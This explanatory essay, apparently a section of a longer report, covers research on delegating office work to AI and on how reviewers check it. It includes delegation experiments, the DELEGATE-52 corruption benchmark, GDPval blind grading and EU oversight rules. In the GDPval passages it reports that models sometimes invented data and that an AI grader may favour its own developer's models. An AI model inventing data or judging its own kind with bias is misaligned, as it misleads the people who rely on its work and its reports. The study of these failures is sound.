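*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) studied how well people choose which tasks to delegate. Its two main experiments had 902 participants and used 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals. For each picture, either the participant or an image-recognition program had to choose the right category from a list. The program was more accurate than the participants when each worked alone, but some pictures were easy for people and hard for the program (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, 2019). Dividing the pictures well between them could therefore produce higher accuracy than either achieved alone.

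When the program passed pictures to a person, the pair did better than the program alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. When the person chose which pictures to pass to the program, the pair did no better than the program alone.

Fügener and his co-authors then taught participants to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. Participants applied this rule consistently, showed little sign of algorithm aversion and seemed to welcome the help. They improved only slightly because they often felt certain about pictures they got wrong and uncertain about pictures they got right. *Collaboration and delegation between humans and AI*, which describes three similar experiments, concludes that people "did not know what they did not know".

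How much delegation helps depends on which tasks a person delegates. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 pictures right and a program gets 80 right, including 18 of the 30 that the person gets wrong. If the person delegates exactly those 30, the pair gets 70 + 18 = 88 right. If the person delegates 30 at random, the pair gets about 73 right, 49 from the person and 24 from the program, which is better than the person working alone but worse than giving the program everything.

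The program had an advantage in delegating because it gave each category a score that works as an estimate of the chance that the category is right, so it could hand over the pictures with low scores. A chatbot that drafts a budget may not provide such a score, which would make it hard for a company to copy the arrangement that worked best.

Nobody reviewed the program's answers in these experiments, so they resemble giving an AI authority more than asking it for a draft. Review could correct some poor decisions to delegate. But under the rule, the manager also delegates the work she is least able to do herself, and she may be equally unable to check it. The professionals who predicted which employees would leave, for example, didn't notice that their predictions were circular. If a manager delegates a tax calculation because she doesn't understand it, someone who does understand it needs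 to review the result.

People also differ in how they delegate. In *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI*, participants classified 100 pictures, and some could delegate any of the last 50 to an AI. The researchers found four patterns of delegation, with different overall performance. Advice to delegate more could therefore help some managers and harm others.

### Working with an AI partner

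The picture experiments divided the work into separate items, but in an office, a person and an AI agent may work on the same document. Ju and Aral (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2026) randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Only people could submit a finished advertisement, so participants could give the agent tasks but not the authority to publish.

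Participants delegated 17 per cent more work to AI partners than to human ones. Compared with all-human teams, teams with an AI made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker. Independent raters judged their text better but their images worse. When the researchers ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

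Partners were randomly assigned, so the extra delegation is good evidence that people treat an AI partner differently. But it does not isolate the effect of the label, because the AI also behaved differently from a human partner. People may have delegated more because of what it did as well as what they believed it was. Ju and Aral suggest that delegating to an AI is socially easier, since people worry about overburdening a colleague or giving them an unfair share of the work.

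Fewer direct edits don't necessarily mean less checking. People in teams with an AI sent 56 per cent more messages, and they may have used some of these to ask the agent for corrections they would otherwise have typed themselves.

More delegation was associated with better text but not better images, and the advertisements became more alike. The paper's abstract states that delegation improved the text, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because participants chose how much to delegate and those who delegated most may also have given clearer instructions. The difference between text and images still suggests that a company should decide on delegation separately for each kind of work, since a chatbot that writes good budget commentary may not make good charts.

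### What founders and managers say they would do

Ju and Aral's participants kept the final decision. In a June 2026 working paper, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning asked 199 founders of North American technology startups whether they would give up that decision when the work was answering customers' inquiries. Buteau summarizes the paper in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*.

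Colaiacovo's *The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)* set out its questions in advance. Founders estimated how often generative AI would handle an inquiry at least as well as a skilled person. They then imagined their firm in 18 months and gave the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they would delegate an inquiry to a person alone, to a person working with AI, and to AI alone. Next, they read true information about AI's current abilities, either optimistic or pessimistic, and could revise their answers.

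On average, founders gave a 74.2 per cent chance to a person working with AI, 42.2 per cent to a person alone and 39.3 per cent to AI alone. The figures add up to more than 100 because founders rated each option separately. The optimistic information raised their estimate of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4, compared with the pessimistic information.

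If the information affected willingness to delegate only by changing beliefs about AI performance, each one-point rise in belief increased willingness by about 0.8 points. The link is strong, but beliefs explained only a minority of the differences in willingness between founders. For example, two founders might agree that AI can handle half of all inquiries, while one gives a 20 per cent chance of delegating to AI alone and the other gives 70. Good news about AI performance could raise both answers by 4 points and leave them 50 points apart. Buteau points out that a founder may think the AI is competent and still worry about damage to the brand or about losing sight of the work.

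A successful review may improve a manager's opinion of the AI tool without persuading her to give up her right to approve its work. If she mainly fears having to explain a wrong budget to the board, another ten good drafts may not change her mind.

The founders were describing their intentions and may act differently in 18 months. They are also an unusual group. Colaiacovo planned to contact about 10,000 people and hoped for about 500 replies, and 66 per cent of those who took part sold something with a generative AI component.

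The same survey shows why spending decisions vary so much. Founders who used AI estimated that they would need, on average, 55 per cent more employees to produce the same work without it. The median estimate was 17 per cent and the most common was zero, so a minority of very high estimates raised the average. The founders were guessing how their firms would run without AI, and those who had invested heavily in it had a reason to guess high.

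*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on managers' plans for both AI and staff. In November 2025, about 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three short videos. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and a neutral one described well-known AI companies.

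The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It also reduced their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, though these should have risen if managers saw AI and staff simply as alternatives. A question that makes managers choose between hiring and AI, like the one in the experiment with identical documents, cannot identify managers who want to cut back on both.

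The productivity video had no detectable average effect, and the data rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Merritt and colleagues think this is because most managers were already optimistic about AI. This can be consistent with the founder study, in which willingness to delegate was 4 points higher after good news than after bad news. Colaiacovo and Koning had no neutral group, so much of that difference could have come from founders who became more cautious after the bad news.

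### What a discovered error changes

A manager who finds a wrong total in a budget learns about the tool from its work in her own department rather than from a video about AI. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 work on algorithm aversion compared reactions to errors by algorithms and by people. According to Fügener and colleagues, its participants lost much more confidence in an algorithm than in humans after mistakes at the same task. They could react this way even when the algorithm was more accurate and made smaller errors.

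Logg and co-authors found in 2019 that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person across several prediction tasks. This is compatible with the finding by Dietvorst and his co-authors, who showed that people react more strongly to an algorithm's errors than to a person's, not that they dislike algorithms in general. A manager could start with more faith in the AI tool than in a new analyst and lose that faith faster.

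Some loss of confidence after a mistake is reasonable. The chance that the next budget is faulty can be estimated simply as (faulty budgets + 1) / (all budgets + 2), where the 1 and 2 are added so that a short record without faults doesn't give an estimate of zero. After four sound budgets the estimate is 1/6, or 17 per cent, and if the fifth is faulty it rises to 2/7, or 29 per cent. After 98 sound budgets the estimate is 1 per cent, and a faulty one raises it only to 2 per cent. One mistake is therefore a good reason to hesitate about a new tool but a poor reason to abandon one with a long record, provided that somebody checked the earlier budgets properly.

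The same formula applies to a human analyst, so a manager who reacts more strongly to the tool's error than to an analyst's may be biased, but she may also have a good reason. If the tool misreads a certain type of contract, it may have made the same mistake in every budget it drafted that month, whereas an analyst might make it once and remember the correction.

The kind of error also matters. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) argues that people predict an AI's performance as they would a person's, assuming that it has a general level of ability and that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In an experiment that paid for accurate predictions, participants relied strongly on how hard a task seemed for humans.

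On this account, a chatbot that gets an easy sum wrong will look incompetent at everything, since a person who can't add up is unlikely to write a sound analysis of a contract. But the chatbot's analysis may still be good. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. A manager impressed by the analysis could stop checking the sums, although a good analysis is little evidence that the sums are right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju note that this problem grows as people use one chatbot for many kinds of task, because its reliability can differ between them.

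It is harder to find experiments in which people catch an error in a chatbot's work and then decide whether to give it more. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to real experience by using Reddit posts about problems people had while delegating to AI agents as the basis for short scenarios in a user study. The failures are realistic, but participants who read about someone else's deleted file have lost nothing and may react more calmly than the owner did. The posts also can't show how often delegation fails, because few people post when an agent succeeds.

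The number of errors a manager finds depends on how carefully she checks. In Lijo's model, the manager believes that one budget in 100 is faulty, when one in ten is. Her 50-second checks would find 1.5 errors in every 100 budgets. That is more than the one she expected, so she has reason to check more carefully and to reconsider how much she delegates.

A slightly more optimistic manager would never learn this. If she believed that 0.9 per cent of budgets were faulty, she would check each one for about 18 seconds and find only 0.6 errors per 100 budgets. The tool would seem better than she had expected. Unless she allowed for the errors she had missed, or somebody complained about them, she would check even less and might delegate more. Lijo's paper does not take the model this far. A company that gives more authority to tools with few recorded errors could therefore favour the tools with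 the least careful reviewers.

### Damage that builds up over several edits

Even a careful review of the first draft may be a poor guide to how the work turns out after many rounds. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, used 19 language models and real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and music notation.

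The test relies on edits that a second instruction can undo. In one accounting task, a model splits a non-profit organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the two, and nobody has to mark the work. The program ignores harmless differences. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

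Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, with no human review between them. The table shows how much of the document survived, where 100 is a perfect match. It also shows how many runs included a serious failure, meaning a single round trip that lost at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure within 2 edits | Within 20 edits |
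|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 71.5% |

The average score across all 19 models after 20 edits was about 50. Occasional large failures accounted for about 80 per cent of the damage.

A short trial can mislead a manager who is deciding whether to delegate more work. With GPT-5.4, 86.1 per cent of runs had no serious failure in the first round trip, and a manager who stopped there would probably be satisfied. But 48 per cent of those runs had a serious failure later. A short trial could also lead her to choose the wrong model, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

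The better models mostly altered content, while the weaker ones mostly deleted it. Altered content is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than deleted content. A budget without its staffing section is obviously incomplete, but one with a wrong salary figure looks the same as a correct one.

The models did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Four of the models scored a further 6 points lower on average when given tools for handling files and running code. Laban and colleagues used only a basic set of tools, though, so a product designed for accountants might do better. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

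Microsoft, the researchers' employer, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure whether users succeed at their tasks, and points out that commercial systems can add their own checks. That is a fair limit on the result, since few offices would split and merge a ledger ten times without anybody looking at it. The scores show how much damage a reviewer might have to find if she let a series of edits run to the end, not how much would remain after her review.

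The type of edit also matters. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models lost almost none of a text's content over six steps in which they were told to reproduce it faithfully. The paper concludes that severe loss requires either a weak model or steps that transform the content. Asking a chatbot to reformat a budget may therefore be much safer than asking it to reclassify every expense.

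Newer models may also do less damage. The most recent ones in the test date from early 2026, and OpenAI's scores had risen in 16 months from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4. If serious failures become rarer but stay just as severe, a manager will need a longer trial to see one.

For now, a manager who delegates a series of edits has good reason to keep the last approved version and compare the document with it after each major change. Otherwise a wrong figure from the third edit can end up in every total calculated in later edits. She can have the tool do all 20 edits but require checks along the way.

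### Following the same reviewers to their next decision

None of these studies measures both how well managers review a document when told who produced it and whether they then actually delegate more work. In the experiment with identical documents, managers were told who produced the document and reviewed it, but they only said what they would recommend. Fügener and colleagues observed real delegation, but participants did not review the AI's answers. Ju and Aral observed people delegating during a shared task, but their partners differed in more than how they were labelled. The founders only stated their intentions.

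An experiment could ask managers to review a budget attributed to either an AI tool or a new analyst. The researchers would randomly decide whether the budget contained an easy-to-find error. Each manager would then divide ten more budgets between the tool and the analyst, and would lose part of a bonus for every error in the finished work. If an error attributed to the tool reduced the tool's share of the ten budgets more than the same error attributed to the analyst reduced the analyst's share, Dietvorst's finding would hold for this kind of work.

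Planting the error at random is important. If the researchers only compared managers who found errors with managers who didn't, they would mostly be comparing careful reviewers with careless ones, who may delegate differently anyway.

The experiment would need about 385 managers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who give the tool the next budget. Testing two labels, each with and without the error in the budget, would require four groups and about 1,540 managers, almost twice as many people as reviewed the identical documents. Testing whether the error matters more under one label than the other would require even more managers.

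The managers should also decide, for each of the ten budgets, whether to see it before it goes out. Otherwise a manager who gives the tool all ten budgets because she plans to check every line would look the same as one who gives it all ten and doesn't plan to look at any of them.

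## Whether reviewers should be told who made the work

A company can hide the producer from its reviewers (blind review) or name it (open review). Blind review is better for comparing AI work with human work, because no label can affect the ratings. The choice is harder when a manager is checking one budget before it goes out. Knowing the producer might help her decide where to look for mistakes, but there is little evidence so far that it helps her find more.

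### What blind review removes

Suppose a finance director wants to know whether the AI tool or the analysts write better budgets. If he tells his managers who made each budget, their scores will reflect both the budget's quality and their opinion of AI. Removing the labels solves most of this problem. Managers may still guess, but since most people guess badly, they will suspect human budgets about as often as AI ones. Their guesses will make the scores less consistent without favouring either producer much. A manager who can recognize AI prose is a bigger problem, because she will react as if the label were still there.

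Blind review also has drawbacks. The manager can't ask the analyst why the travel figure rose, or check first for the mistakes the AI tool usually makes. If she wrote the prompt herself, she already knows that AI made the budget. Accountability is a weaker objection, because the company can record who made each budget and tell the manager after she signs. Open review depends on workers being honest about their use of AI, and many are not.

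### Professionals who graded unlabelled work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, used blind review on a large scale. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations, based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices in writing. Epoch AI, a research organization that also publishes the results, describes each comparison as a win, tie or loss for the model against the human expert.

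The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers acknowledge that graders may have worked out which model they were reading. This could have raised or lowered the scores, depending on what each grader thought of AI. Asking graders to guess the source after each ranking would show how often the blinding failed.

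*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks to study AI's energy consumption, hides more from its judge. A program extracts a cleaned-up version of each piece of work, masks who made it and balances the order in which the two versions appear. But the judge is an AI model, and hiding names may not be enough to make it impartial. GDPval's own automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when assessing capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

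Human graders did not agree with one another very closely either. They scored 71 per cent on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders flipping coins would score 50 per cent. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version, about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured GPT-5's. A finance director who asks one manager to compare two unlabelled budgets will therefore get a fair opinion but not a very reliable one, and needs several graders or many budgets.

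GDPval scores have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* gives roughly 74 per cent for the top model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The professional-work results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) come from a different test, GDPval-AA. It gives Elo scores, which rank models against one another as chess ratings rank players, but do not measure how often a model matches a professional. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. The test is also graded differently. Its first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the current version uses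 a panel of judges, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

A high GDPval score is also a poor reason to check less. It measures how often graders thought the AI's work at least as good as one professional's, and a budget with a wrong total can still meet that standard. When GPT-5's work lost the comparison, experts most often judged it usable but weaker than the human version. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29 per cent of the time, and catastrophic about 3 per cent of the time.

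### How long careful review takes

GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work that would take a professional 404 minutes to produce. Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to estimate what AI saves if an expert reviews every draft and redoes the unsatisfactory ones by hand:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, reviewing it takes 109 minutes, and doing the task by hand takes 404 minutes. Only 39 per cent of drafts are good enough, and the rest must be redone by hand, so the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 1.12 times as fast as doing all the work by hand. If nobody reviewed or redid the drafts, it would be 90 times as fast.

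Review time also limits how much time better models can save. Lijo points out that even if every GPT-5 draft were good enough, the work would be at most 3.6 times as fast. Using AI saves time only if more than about 28 per cent of drafts are good enough. For GPT-4o the share was 12.5 per cent, so using it made the work slower.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Graders were comparing pieces of work, so checking a single draft may take less than 109 minutes. The formula also assumes that the expert always recognizes an unsatisfactory draft, but the managers who reviewed identical documents missed more than half of the errors. It includes the time to review AI work but not human work, although Patwardhan and colleagues note that supervisors commonly review both. If human work also needed 109 minutes of review, AI would make the whole process about 1.2 times as fast, rather than 1.12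 times.

### Experts who knew that AI had done the research

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used open review. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

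These judges knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions with their own methods, had helped set up the experiment, and are co-authors of the study. They could therefore have marked a paper down because AI wrote it or because it took a different approach from theirs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both risks and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

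The AI label alone probably does not explain the rejections. The penalties in the rating experiments were mostly modest, while these papers were far below the standard for acceptance. The judges were also impressed by the literature reviews and the agent's ability to run real experiments, and they found its first hypotheses similar to their own. Their criticisms were specific, such as hand-picked examples and a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

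An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers made many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. This is weaker support than it appears, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same result. Another AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues have good reasons to doubt blind review of AI research. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

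Those problems come from hurried reviewers and hidden failures, however, and naming the producer would not fix them. Experts could have several days to review a paper without knowing who wrote it, and developers could report every submission. The judges' unusual expertise is hard to combine with blinding, because anyone who has worked on an unpublished question will wonder where another paper on it came from. A good follow-up would mix the agent's papers with human papers on related questions and give them to other specialists without names. The present study is strong evidence about the two papers it covers, but so small a sample is much weaker evidence about AI research in general.

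### Whether the producer's name helps find errors

Telling reviewers who made the work would improve checking if AI and people made different mistakes and reviewers knew what to look for. When GDPval's graders preferred human work to a model's, they gave their reasons. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the most common reason was failure to follow instructions, while for GPT-5 it was formatting. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files or did not use the data supplied. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

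These differences suggest that "made with AI" is too vague to help reviewers look for errors, and that the name of the model would be more useful, though it could soon become a poor guide too. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares until the researchers added instructions to check the formatting, which removed them all. GDPval doesn't list the typical faults of the human work, so it can't show how much they differ from the models' faults.

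An extension of Lijo's search formula shows how much the difference matters. Suppose 10 in every 100 budgets contain an error, and half the budgets come from AI and half from analysts. Most AI errors are in the spreadsheet, and the same share of analysts' errors are in the commentary. The manager has ten minutes per budget, and an error in either part takes five minutes to find on average. The table shows how many budgets per 100 would go out with an error if she divided her time as well as possible.

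| Where the 10 errors are | Producer unknown | Producer known | Label wrong but believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the usual place, 2 in the other | 3.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 6 in the usual place, 4 in the other | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

In the first row, knowing the producer prevents about a fifth of the escaped errors, because the manager spends 8.5 of her ten minutes on the riskier part. In the second row, knowing makes almost no difference. Because a wrong label does more harm than a correct one does good, the advantage in the first row disappears once about 22 per cent of the labels are wrong, if she believes every label. Concealed AI use could make that many labels wrong in some offices.

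The experiments on real people do not show which row is closer to the truth. Wiles and colleagues found no average difference in error detection between the labels, but they planted the same errors under each one, so looking for "AI mistakes" could not have helped. The editors in Hazra and colleagues' experiment did slightly better when they knew an abstract came from AI, but that could be due to chance. A better test would collect real errors from budgets made by AI and by people, plant them in new budgets, and tell only some managers whether the errors came from AI or people.

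### Remedies and the evidence for them

Several remedies could make review more reliable whether or not the manager knows who produced the work, but most are supported more by argument than by evidence.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A named human owner for each AI agent | Wiles and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |
| Minimum review standards | Wiles and colleagues recommend them but did not test them |
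| Planted errors as a routine audit | Experiments use them to measure detection, which does not show that routine use improves it |
| Sources and tests that make checking cheaper | Lijo's model predicts a benefit, but he did not test it on people |
| Rating the work before learning who made it | GDPval shows that blind grading is practical, but it did not test a later reveal |

The argument for naming an owner is that people work harder when they expect to answer for the result. Wiles and colleagues cite research in which people who expected others to evaluate their judgements examined information more carefully. But the owner and the reviewer may be different people. If the head of finance owns the AI agent and a manager signs its budgets, the manager may feel less responsible than before, because there is somebody else to blame. The company would do better to make clear what each is responsible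 for.

Wiles and colleagues suggest review standards to stop managers from asking for a second review instead of doing the first one properly. A standard could require the manager to compare certain totals with their sources before she can ask for a second review. In Lijo's budget example, requiring at least five minutes of review would cut the share of budgets signed with an error from 8.5 to 3.7 per cent for the manager who underestimates the error rate, provided that she spent the time searching. A rule about which figures to check is probably harder to evade than a minimum review time.

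Planted errors would let the company measure checking without relying on managers' confidence. They would also help managers who check so little that they never discover how many errors they miss. If a manager catches 16 of 40 planted errors in a year, she probably catches between 25 and 55 per cent of such errors overall. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who is barely checking, but not to rank two careful managers. The company has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the budget. The errors must also resemble real ones, since a manager who spots an obvious typing mistake may still miss a wrong formula.

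The company also needs to find the real errors that remain. Lijo proposes having someone audit finished work without knowing whether the worker used AI. The company could tell the manager who produced each budget when she reviews it, and have a blind auditor check a sample later, so that the auditor's opinion of AI can't affect the comparison between AI and human budgets.

Links to sources, automatic tests and lists of changes make errors quicker to find. In Lijo's model, this means that fewer errors are missed, but the review isn't always shorter. With the values in his example, the manager saves time on checking and repairs only if more than about 2.3 per cent of budgets are faulty. When the share of faulty budgets is just high enough to make checking worthwhile, easier checking gives her a reason to check more. Links help more with wrong figures than with missing ones, because a budget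 has no link for a cost that the AI left out.

The company could get some of the benefits of both kinds of review by having the manager score the budget and flag its errors before she learns who made it, then search again for that producer's usual mistakes. If her score changed but she found no new errors, that would suggest the label had influenced her. If she found a new error, that would suggest that knowing the producer helped, although part of the gain could come from looking twice. To separate these effects, the company could have some managers search again without telling them who made the budget.

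### The European Union's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. These requirements assume that overseers know they are dealing with AI, so a company could not easily meet them through blind review alone. But being aware of automation bias does not guarantee that overseers will catch more errors, and the article sets no minimum detection rate. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, while a tool that only drafts internal budgets would probably fall outside the rules. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according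 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
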